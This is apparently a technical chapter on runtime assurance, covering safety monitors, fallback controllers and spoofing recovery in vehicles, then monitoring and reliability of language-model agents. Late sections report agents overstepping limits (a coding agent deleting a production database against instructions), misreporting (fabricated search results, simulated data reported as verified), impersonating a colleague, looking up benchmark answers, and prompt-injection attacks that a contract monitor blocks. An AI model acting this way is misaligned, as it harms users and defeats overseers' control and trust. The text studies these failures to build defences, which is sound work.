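*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car still meets its safety requirement because it has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent a crash. The monitor therefore has to check whether the fallback controller could still prevent a violation. The recoverable set consists of the states from which it could.

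For the delivery vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set contains every combination of distance d and speed v for which d is at least v²/10. At 15 m/s that is 22.5 m. But a monitor that waited until the obstacle was 22.5 m away would act too late. It checks only every 0.1 seconds, and between checks the unverified planner could do anything, including accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check the vehicle could travel

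15 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² ≈ 1.5 m

and reach 15.2 m/s. From that speed the fallback needs 15.2²/10 ≈ 23.1 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the obstacle is less than about 24.6 m away.

If a check finds the obstacle 24.7 m away, the planner keeps control. In the worst case, the fallback takes over 0.1 seconds later and stops the vehicle a few centimetres short of the obstacle. With a threshold of 22.5 m, the planner would also keep control after a check at 22.6 m, and the vehicle could then hit the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. Less frequent checks require a much larger threshold, such as 44.9 m for one check per second.

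This calculation assumes that the brakes act as soon as the fallback takes over. Adding the 0.4-second delay from the perception contract raises the threshold to 30.7 m, which is more than the 28.5 m at which the perception program is guaranteed to report an obstacle. The contract's figure did not allow for a monitoring period or for a planner that accelerates towards the obstacle. The engineers would have to extend the detection range or lower the speed limit to about 14.4 m/s.

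### The ASTM pattern

ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), turns this idea into a pattern for approving unmanned aircraft. It has five parts:

- The complex function is the unverified controller.
- The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what the trusted parts can rely on.
- The safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold.
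- One or more recovery functions can take over.
- The switch passes exactly one controller's commands to the aircraft.

The designer sets an outer limit, called the predefined bounds, and a trigger threshold inside it. If the aircraft crosses the outer limit, the whole arrangement has failed. For the delivery vehicle, the outer limit is contact with the obstacle and the threshold is 24.6 m. The gap between them must allow for everything from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre, including the time to choose and start a recovery function. A wider gap is safer but causes more false alarms, so the standard recommends that designers also specify an acceptable false-alarm rate.

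The designer must also work out where the protection applies. If D_RF is the set of conditions in which some recovery function works, and D_M the set in which some monitor can detect trouble, the protected set is

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

If the delivery vehicle's fallback works day and night but its monitor needs daylight, the vehicle may operate only by day.

The ASTM standard warns designers not to use this architecture to make up for a badly designed controller. The more often the fallback is needed, the more often it will fail. If it fails in one of every 10,000 emergency stops, a planner that triggers it once every 100 hours causes one failure per million hours, while a planner that triggers it every hour causes 100.

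### Handing control back

Suppose the delivery vehicle brakes behind a van, and the van then pulls away. If the monitor returned control as soon as the gap exceeded 24.6 m, the planner might accelerate and the monitor would brake again a tenth of a second later. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out the brakes and confuses the drivers behind. The usual remedy is hysteresis, such as returning control only when the gap has stayed above 35 m for two seconds. Hysteresis can prolong a disagreement between redundant channels, but here a single monitor makes the decision.

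The monitor should also check that the planner's commands are acceptable again. If the planner is still faulty, each return of control leads to another emergency stop, so the fallback should sometimes keep control until the end of the trip.

A safety filter changes the planner's command only as much as safety requires, instead of switching controllers outright. Hobbs and colleagues describe these changes as smooth. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, object that a filter can turn on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set. It may also have to solve a difficult optimisation problem in every control cycle, with no guarantee of finishing in time.

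### Choosing among several fallbacks

A fallback with a small recoverable set forces the monitor to intervene early. Jäger and colleagues reduce this problem by using more than one. Their robot drives along pavements at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. One fallback drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more positions, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. Before deployment, a computer works out each fallback's recoverable set for different curvatures of the path. During the trip, the robot uses the sets that match the curvature ahead and follows four rules:

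1. The main controller stays in control as long as at least one fallback could recover from the predicted next position.
2. When none could, the last fallback that qualified takes over.
3. During recovery, a faster fallback takes over once the robot is predicted to enter its recoverable set. Control never returns to a slower one, so this switching must end.
4. The main controller resumes when the robot is well inside a small region around the path where the fallback is provably stable.

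The researchers first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used in the proofs. They ran 1,000 trials of each setup and reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in every trial. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path. Having both fallbacks available gave the main controller only slightly more freedom. It kept control until the robot was on average 0.44 m off the path, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m for the single fallbacks.

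The real robot did much worse when the monitor predicted only one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds, ahead. It strayed by as much as 11.4 m because its real motion differed from the equations. With a prediction 0.5 seconds ahead, each fallback on its own kept the robot within the limit. With both fallbacks available, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 interventions, when it switched directly to the faster one. With a prediction 0.75 seconds ahead, the robot stayed within 0.69 m in every setup.

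In a final trial on an urban track, a neural network drove the robot and the monitor checked 0.6 seconds ahead. The robot stayed within 0.42 m of the path in all three runs. The safety proof covers only the simplified equations, so the real robot's safety margin came from experiment.

### Guarantees that hold for any planner

The Simplex architecture normally assumes that the advanced controller proposes one action at a time, but many learned planners generate a batch of candidates or try again after a rejection. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that these practices can defeat a gate that checks proposals one by one.

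Suppose the gate wrongly admits 5% of unsafe proposals, and the vehicle is in a situation where everything the planner proposes is unsafe. The gate rejects a given proposal with probability 0.95. If its errors are independent, it rejects all of k proposals with probability 0.95ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

This risk is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50, even though the planner isn't designed to deceive the gate. The figures depend on how the errors are related. If the gate is wrong about either all the proposals or none, the risk stays at 5%. If no two errors occur together, the risk reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20.

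The solution is to certify a whole set of actions before looking at any proposal. The planner may carry out any action in the set, and any other proposal activates the fallback. The planner can then carry out an unsafe action only if the set contains one. If the probability that it does is at most α, the probability that the planner carries out an unsafe action is also at most α, however many proposals it tries. No smaller bound would hold for every planner, because a planner with access to the true state could pick an unsafe action whenever the set contained one.

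The gate builds the set by computing which states are consistent with the sensor readings and admitting only actions that are safe in all of them. Suppose the delivery vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and its sensors place an obstacle between 24.2 and 28 m away. Holding that speed for another 0.1 seconds requires 24.0 m, so the set includes it. Accelerating requires 24.6 m, so the set excludes it, although it would be safe if the obstacle were 28 m away. The planner can submit 50 proposals without adding to the risk, because the gate checks them all against the same distance estimate.

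If the gate calculates the set without random steps or errors, the probability of a safety violation during the whole trip is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state ever lies outside the estimated range, and η is the probability that the safety analysis of the fallback and the certified actions fails. The range must contain the true values of all quantities at once. If a state has 13 quantities, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time.

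A developer could then retrain or replace the planner without a new safety argument, as long as the state estimate, the gate and the fallback stay the same. The planner must control the brakes and steering only through the gate, and the gate must apply its check even when the planner reports high confidence.

This result is valuable for certifiers because planners change often. However, Wan and colleagues prove it without testing it in an experiment, and they assume engineers can determine which actions are safe in each state. The hardest part of the safety case also remains. For the delivery vehicle, Γ includes the chance that the perception program misses a child.

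### When two situations look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every gate. Suppose the object ahead is either a rock, which the vehicle must not hit, or an empty paper bag, which it can safely drive over. Three numbers describe the gate's performance:

- α is the highest acceptable probability that the certified set contains an unsafe action when the object is a rock.
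- β is the highest acceptable probability that the gate refuses to let the vehicle drive on when the object is a bag.
- δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any given event in the readings has with a rock and with a bag. At 0 the readings are indistinguishable, and at 1 they always differ.

With a rock ahead, the gate admits "drive on" with probability at most α. Its verdict depends only on the readings and its own random choices, so replacing the rock with a bag changes the probability of that verdict by at most δ. With a bag ahead, the gate therefore admits "drive on" with probability at most α + δ. To be useful, it has to do so with probability at least 1 − β. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or

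α + β + δ ≥ 1

If δ is 0.3 and the gate may make the dangerous mistake only 1% of the time, it must refuse to drive at least 69% of the time when the object is a bag. If the readings are indistinguishable, that minimum rises to 99%. A better sensor lowers the minimum by raising δ, but a better algorithm cannot lower it. Repeated readings also help, but only if the sensors respond at least slightly differently to rocks and bags.

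The vehicle can still operate safely. The engineers may be able to rule out one of the two situations in advance, or the vehicle can choose an action that is safe in both, such as steering round the object. If no such action exists, the fallback has to take over. A vehicle with imperfect sensors must therefore make some unnecessary stops to stay safe, even when no component is faulty.

### Restarts and saved states

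A restart often clears a software fault and can also remove an attacker's code from memory. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) distinguishes revival, which restarts a component after it fails, from rejuvenation, which restarts a working component to prevent trouble.

A vehicle keeps moving while its computer restarts. If the delivery vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the restart takes two seconds, it covers 30 m before the fallback can brake, so it needs 52.5 m of clear road to stop instead of 22.5 m. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) finds that a longer restart shrinks the set of states that the trusted controller can protect. The paper tests full restarts by injecting faults into controllers for an inverted pendulum and a helicopter with three degrees of freedom, both of which need frequent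 corrections to stay stable. Running the fallback on a separate computer lets it take control during the restart but requires extra hardware.

Preventive restarts also need careful timing, because an attacker who takes over the main controller can do harm until the next restart. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* (2018) derives timing limits from the states that a safety controller can handle, and runs that controller immediately after each restart.

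A restart cannot repair broken hardware, and a program with a bug will fail again when it receives the same input. Restarting can also make matters worse, as it did when a Boeing 777's air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers.

Rollback, which returns software to an earlier saved state, keeps more of the work done so far and is a natural remedy for software agents. In a vehicle, the saved state goes out of date quickly. At 15 m/s, a ten-second-old world model describes the surroundings of a place 150 m back. To use it, the vehicle has to calculate how far it has moved and turned since then.

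### Replacing corrupted sensor readings

The same kind of calculation can replace a sensor that has failed or is under attack. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who sends false satellite signals that make a drone appear higher than it is. The software detects that the reported height does not fit the drone's control commands and replaces it with heights predicted from a physical model. The other sensors can correct the prediction if they are still trustworthy, but without them errors build up. If the delivery vehicle misjudges its speed by 2%, its estimated position is off by 3 m after ten seconds.

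In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) combine reconstructed readings with a recovery controller, which they trained in simulation to obey 12 rules, such as keeping 5 m from obstacles and staying inside a permitted area. The controller takes over when a separate detector reports an attack. They tested it against obvious attacks, which distort a reading suddenly, and stealthy ones, which change it gradually. A recovery counted as successful if the vehicle got within 5 m of its destination without crashing or stalling.

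| Test | Missions | Successful recoveries | Intended rule violations that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vehicles, obvious attacks | 1,200 | 92.1% | 13.5% |
| Simulated vehicles, stealthy attacks | 1,200 | 90.4% | 14.8% |
| Real drone, both kinds | 20 | 90% | 10% |
| Real ground rover, both kinds | 20 | 100% | 5% |

Five earlier methods succeeded in only 37.5% to 46% of simulated missions under obvious attacks, and most of their failures ended in collisions. SpecGuard had no collisions, and in its failed simulated missions the vehicle missed the destination by more than 5 m. Both its reconstructed readings and its own controller contributed to this result. When the researchers kept the reconstructed readings but used the vehicle's original controller, success fell to 45.8%, because that controller overcompensates during an attack.

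These results are good but fall well short of what a certifier would need. Twenty successful missions are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. Dash and colleagues added the false readings in software instead of transmitting real signals, and normally attacked one type of sensor at a time. When they attacked the satellite receiver and the gyroscope together, rule violations rose to 24%. They show that the recovery controller usually works, but it is a neural network without a safety proof. It is therefore not a trusted fallback in the Simplex sense, and a certifier would still want a simpler backup behind it.

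Later trials have been similarly encouraging and similarly limited:

- *ARMOR* (2025) reports an average success rate of 88% for a drone under five kinds of attack, with no crashes.
- In *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), a drone stayed out of unsafe regions while one of its two sensor units was under attack.
- *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) deals with prolonged attacks on several sensors better than earlier methods, but its authors tested it only on a simulated cart that balances a pole.

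Some attacks leave the readings consistent with one another. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) studies false satellite signals that shift a whole group of drones together, so the distances between them still look right. Its remedy gives some drones an independent position reference and has the others measure their distance from those drones. In simulated flights with slow attacks, the average error was about 0.45 m for drones with their own reference and 0.56 m for those without. In a separate simulation with eight drones, the satellite positions drifted by 10.1 m, but the recovered positions were 0.39 m out. The method depends on the independent references, which an attacker might also target.

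### When a stop is unsafe or unavailable

A driverless vehicle that cannot continue normally tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) point out that this approach assumes that less movement means less risk and that the surroundings will adapt to a stationary vehicle. The second assumption often proves false. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in traffic lanes in a San Francisco neighbourhood, and in 2026 one reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting in Austin.

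In "minimal risk manoeuvre", "minimal" means only the lowest risk available at the time. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a stop on the hard shoulder is usually much safer than one in a motorway lane, but that the shoulder may become unsafe as traffic changes. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

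Under the EU rules, the vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone. A 2024 ISO standard always requires human involvement. Kröger and Brettin find that neither the rules nor the standards specify what to do when the cause remains, or when the vehicle has lost only some of its abilities, such as its backup power supply.

A remote operator can leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place. Each choice has dangers. The radio link might fail halfway through the move, or the faulty vehicle might swerve into the next lane. In some cases, staying and moving may both be unacceptably dangerous. Kröger and Brettin base this analysis on scenarios from two brainstorming sessions, so it identifies possible dangers without estimating how often they occur.

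A sensible precaution is to exclude from the operational design domain any place where a stop would be unacceptable. The planner can also follow a rule to this effect, for example that the delivery vehicle should not enter a railway crossing unless there is room for it on the far side. The recoverable set then includes only states from which the vehicle can reach an acceptable stopping place, instead of every state from which it can brake in time.

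An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. The US Air Force's F-16 fighters have a system that takes over when a collision with the ground is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case. The system gives control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, so a safe landing still depends on the pilot waking up or on another controller that can land.

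Small drones can land almost anywhere, but Dash and colleagues warn that an emergency landing may put a drone in a dangerous place or in an attacker's hands. The delivery vehicle's fallback has to work for only about three seconds to stop from 15 m/s. A larger aircraft may be an hour from a runway, so its fallback may have to work for 1,200 times as long and has more opportunity to fail.

Fuel and battery charge also limit the recoverable set. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and has four minutes of charge left can reach only landing sites within 2.4 km in still air. A monitor that checks only for collisions would let it fly out of range of every landing site. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) demonstrated a similar problem with simulated cars that had a limited travel budget, required checkpoints and restricted areas. Faulty route commands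 were injected into 108 runs. An ordinary Simplex monitor detected none of the faults, and 44% of the missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission raised this to 73%. For an aircraft, such a monitor would have to compare the remaining fuel with the distance to a usable runway throughout the flight, and divert while one is still within reach.

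## Trials of language-model agents

Suppose the company that runs the delivery vehicles uses a language-model agent to answer its customers. A customer complains that a parcel arrived late. The model writes a request to a software tool, such as "look up order 5512". The surrounding program, called the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final reply. The agent may issue a refund, change a booking or send an e-mail before it replies.

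A language-model agent can act differently each time it receives the same request. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same complaint may bring a refund one time and a refusal the next. Engineers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable word. Some variation remains because servers group requests differently from moment to moment, which changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is picked, and everything after it may differ. Small numerical differences also make redundant channels disagree when a value is near a threshold.

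The agent also acts on services it does not control. The delivery vehicle can fall back to stopping at the kerb, but an agent that stops after cancelling one flight and before booking another leaves the passenger without a seat. The damage can be serious, as when a coding agent on Replit deleted a company's production database despite instructions forbidding it.

### Twelve measures of reliability

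In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA's questions require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used the 165 in its validation set. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

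Each agent attempted every task five times, at zero temperature if the model allowed it. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. They calculated twelve measures, each from 0 to 1:

| Group | Measure | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | success or failure in repeated runs of a task |
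| | Action mix | how often each kind of action occurs in each run |
| | Action order | the sequence of actions in each run |
| | Resources | how much the cost and time vary between runs |
| Predictability | Calibration | stated confidence against the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | the squared gap between confidence and outcome |
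| Robustness | Faults | accuracy when tools fail |
| | Environment | accuracy when formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Wording | accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Safety | Compliance | the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm | the severity of the violations that occur |

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

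#### The outcome measure

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs on a task, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest at ¼, when p is one half. Outcome consistency is 1 minus the variance as a share of this maximum:

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

The benchmark score is the average of the task scores. A task that the agent completes nine times out of ten scores 0.8² = 0.64. If the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row on that task is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

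Accuracy alone does not reveal this problem. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but the first has an outcome consistency of 0.64 and the second has an outcome consistency of 1. If eight customers make the same request, the first agent has only a 43% chance of serving all of them correctly. The second is certain to serve all eight correctly for nine kinds of request out of ten, and the company can exclude the tenth from the agent's operational design domain.

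A high score does not imply high accuracy, because an agent that always fails also scores 1. Accuracy does limit how low the score can be. Since the formula is a convex function of p, the average score cannot fall below the formula's value at the average accuracy. An agent with 50% accuracy could score anything from 0 to 1, but one with 12.9% accuracy must score at least 0.55. Using only five runs also raises the score slightly. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

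A February 2026 preprint covered 14 models and reported much lower consistency for some of them. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the preprint's formula gave every task with mixed outcomes a score of 0, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version uses the formula above.

### Consistency and predictability in fifteen models

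Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, possibly because GAIA's open-ended questions give agents more ways to go wrong.

Outcome consistency on GAIA ranges from 0.58 to 0.84 on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for that test. The least accurate agent, which answers 12.9% of questions correctly, shares the top consistency score with agents that answer over 70% correctly. GPT-5.5 scores 0.60 for consistency, although Princeton's *Agent* page for the model lists its accuracy as 62.8%. With five runs per question, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04, so a score of 0.60 means that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Agents that score 0.84 still had mixed results on between 17%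 and 25%.

The agents chose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but the order of those actions varied more. This makes it harder for a certifier to predict from a few recorded sessions how an agent will do the same job next time. Costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a problem.

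Most agents handled failed tools and changed formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, with wording scores on GAIA ranging from 0.66 to 1. An agent may therefore retry correctly after a server error but fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

Predictability depends on both calibration, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates successes from failures. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which tasks it failed. AUROC measures discrimination as the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

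The following comparison of newer and older models uses Princeton's *Provider* page for Google, along with Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA | 46.7% | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
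| Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench | 59.0% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash is more accurate and better calibrated than its predecessor, but on GAIA its confidence ratings are much less useful for identifying wrong answers. GPT-5.5 improved on both measures of predictability on τ-bench. Sending the least confident cases to a human would therefore help with GPT-5.5 but hardly at all with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The researchers asked for the confidence ratings only after each task was finished, which is too late to prevent an action such as a refund.

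The newest models broke fewer rules on τ-bench than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. GPT-5.5 still broke at least one rule in about 6% of tasks. An older model, GPT-4o, judged these violations, and its reliability is uncertain.

These results come from only two benchmarks, one of which has just 26 tasks, and each was run with a single harness. Newer models have since superseded the most recent ones in the tracker, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers also found that agents could look up the answers to GAIA's questions, in a file stored with the task or on websites that host the benchmark. They closed these loopholes for the final version. A benchmark score used in an assurance case would need the same kind of audit, because a score earned by looking up answers doesn't measure how well the agent will do the real job.

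### Checking a session against contracts

An unreliable agent may still be acceptable if something stops its harmful actions before they take effect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a monitor that sits between the agent and its tools. It applies assume-guarantee contracts, like those between a vehicle's components, to a sequence of tool calls. For example, the assumption might be that the company's policy service returns valid authorisations, and the agent's guarantee might be that it issues refunds only within the authorised limit.

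Engineers write each contract in temporal logic, or a language model drafts it from a policy document and translates it back into plain language for a person to review. ContrAgent then converts it into a monitor. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks simple facts, such as which tool the agent is about to call, the amount, and how often it has used that tool. The check uses no language model, so the same session always gets the same verdict.

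Suppose the delivery company has three rules: a refund needs prior approval, no refund may exceed $42, and the agent must send a confirmation after each refund. A session could proceed as follows:

| Event | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes a $40 refund | no approval yet | monitor blocks the call |
| Agent obtains approval | no violation | session continues |
| Agent proposes a $50 refund | over the limit | monitor blocks the call |
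| Agent proposes a $40 refund | no violation | bank pays, confirmation is now due |
| Agent tries to finish | confirmation missing | monitor asks for it |
| Session ends without it | violation | monitor records the failure |

The first two rules are safety properties, so the monitor can enforce them before any money moves. The third has no deadline, so a violation becomes certain only when the session ends. By default, ContrAgent blocks a forbidden call and removes it from the monitored record. It can also substitute a safe call or refer the decision to a human. In each case it reports to the agent which contract was involved and, where possible, what to do next. If a tool's result violates an assumption, ContrAgent can withhold the result from the agent, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

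#### Compliance and task success

Xiao and colleagues tested this on SOPBench, which gives agents operating procedures in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. Some tasks are permitted and others forbidden. The agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 40 tasks per setting and three trials:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
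| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The other two methods also blocked most forbidden tasks, but they refused many permitted ones, and more as the procedures grew longer. The agent with the procedure in its instructions completed 87% of permitted tasks under the shortest procedures but only 18% under those with ten or more constraints. ContrAgent never fell below 77%. With a weaker model, the agent that relied on instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The result with the weaker model is more valuable to a certifier because it suggests that a company could replace the model and keep much of the evidence for compliance.

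The test was favourable to contracts, however, because SOPBench supplies its procedures as explicit trees of conditions, which the researchers converted into contracts. Real policies contain vague phrases such as "in exceptional circumstances", and a mistake in translating them into contracts would produce a monitor that reliably enforces the wrong rule. ContrAgent also grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three researchers work.

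#### Attacks and forbidden routes

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks in which someone had hidden instructions in an e-mail or other text that the agent read. ContrAgent blocked tool calls whose recipient or other target came from such a text and was not part of the task. Across 22 models, this cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and wrongly blocked 0.8% of legitimate work. The monitor identified legitimate targets from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a company would not have. In 82% of the attacks that it missed, the agent made no malicious tool call, for example because the attacker only wanted a misleading reply. A replay also cannot show what the agent would have done after the block.

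An agent can complete a task while breaking the rules. In a third test, on customer-service sessions, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks four times in a row, depending on the setting. When the researchers also required it to obey every rule they could check, the figure fell to 0% in all three settings. The 0% overstates the problem, because over 97% of the successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. That violation is less serious than an unauthorised refund, so a certifier would want the two counted separately.

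### Where errors enter long runs

Contracts on tool calls do not catch an agent that breaks no written rule but believes something false. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

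Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use this run as an example and analyse 95 other failed runs of multi-agent systems. They looked for the origin of each failure, the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In 42% of the runs, the origin was a wrong decision made despite adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never carried out. Misread or ignored observations accounted for 11%, and the rest included faulty tools and garbled handovers between agents.

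In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of failures, the original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came a further 67% of the run later. In 72% of all 95 runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the failure, but the agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

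A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, and the usual response was to retry or make a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents repeated the same mistake through different actions. The sample exaggerates this problem because it contains only failed runs, and a run in which a new plan corrected the mistake would probably have succeeded.

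The researchers then judged which safeguards could have both detected the error and acted on it:

| Safeguard | Runs reached |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| Rule that ends a stalled run | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
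| Policy enforced during the run | 32% |
| Tests of the result | 21% |

ContrAgent's rules are closest to the policy enforced during the run, so by this estimate they would have no effect on about two-thirds of such failures. The independent judge does best in the estimate, but nobody reran the agents with any of these safeguards. The study also has no successful runs from which to estimate false alarms, and a judge that stopped a run at every contradiction might stop many good runs too.

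#### Locating the decisive error automatically

The language model Claude analyzed the runs, with a separate copy reading each one from beginning to end and following a written protocol. Nobody has yet checked how well its labels agree with those of human readers using the same protocol. The Who&When runs allow a partial comparison because people had already marked the decisive step in each, which is the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude did not use these human labels.

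The step that Claude identified as the origin of the failure exactly matched the step that people had labelled as decisive in 45% of the 88 runs. It was within one step of the label in 59% of all runs, 66% of short runs and 45% of long runs, which have a median of 33 steps. The origin and the decisive step can legitimately differ. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agents later acted on. It was later in 11 runs, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that people had marked and a different error caused the failure.

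Some of the human labels also blame the wrong component. In 25 of the 58 longer, hand-built runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Annotators blamed one of the other agents in 21 of these 25 runs. A program trained to reproduce such labels would learn the same error.

This is good enough to tell an engineer where to start reading. It is weaker support for letting a program decide how far back to restore an agent, because in long runs the two labels were more than one step apart over half the time. A direct test would be to correct the suspected step, continue the run from there, and count how often the agent succeeds.

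### What a checkpoint restores

Wang and colleagues estimate that returning the agents to their state just before the origin of the failure would have been enough for recovery in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. The remaining four had errors in shared data that a local restore could not have corrected.

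These runs were relatively easy to restore, because in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system. A checkpoint usually contains the agent's text, its memory and perhaps its files. Restoring it does not undo a payment or an e-mail, because the payment is recorded at the bank and the e-mail is in the recipient's inbox. In the simulated software company, restoring the agent would have removed its memory of renaming the account but left the wrong name in place, so the agent would have resumed with a false belief about the account's name.

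A restored agent may also repeat an action. Suppose the delivery company's agent saves a checkpoint and then sends the bank the request "Refund $40, order 5512, late parcel". The bank pays, but the connection drops before its reply reaches the agent. The harness restores the checkpoint, and the agent, which now has no record of the refund, writes a new request, "Refund $40.00 for order 5512, delivery delay". The bank pays again, so the customer receives $80.

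Ordinary software prevents duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when a program repeats a request. If the bank has already handled that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. But a language model writes the request afresh each time, so a key computed from the wording changes whenever the wording does. The harness should therefore create the key from facts that do not change, such as the order number and the purpose of the payment. It must also distinguish a repeated refund from a legitimate second one, for example when two parcels in the same order arrive late.

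### Recording, reversing and remembering

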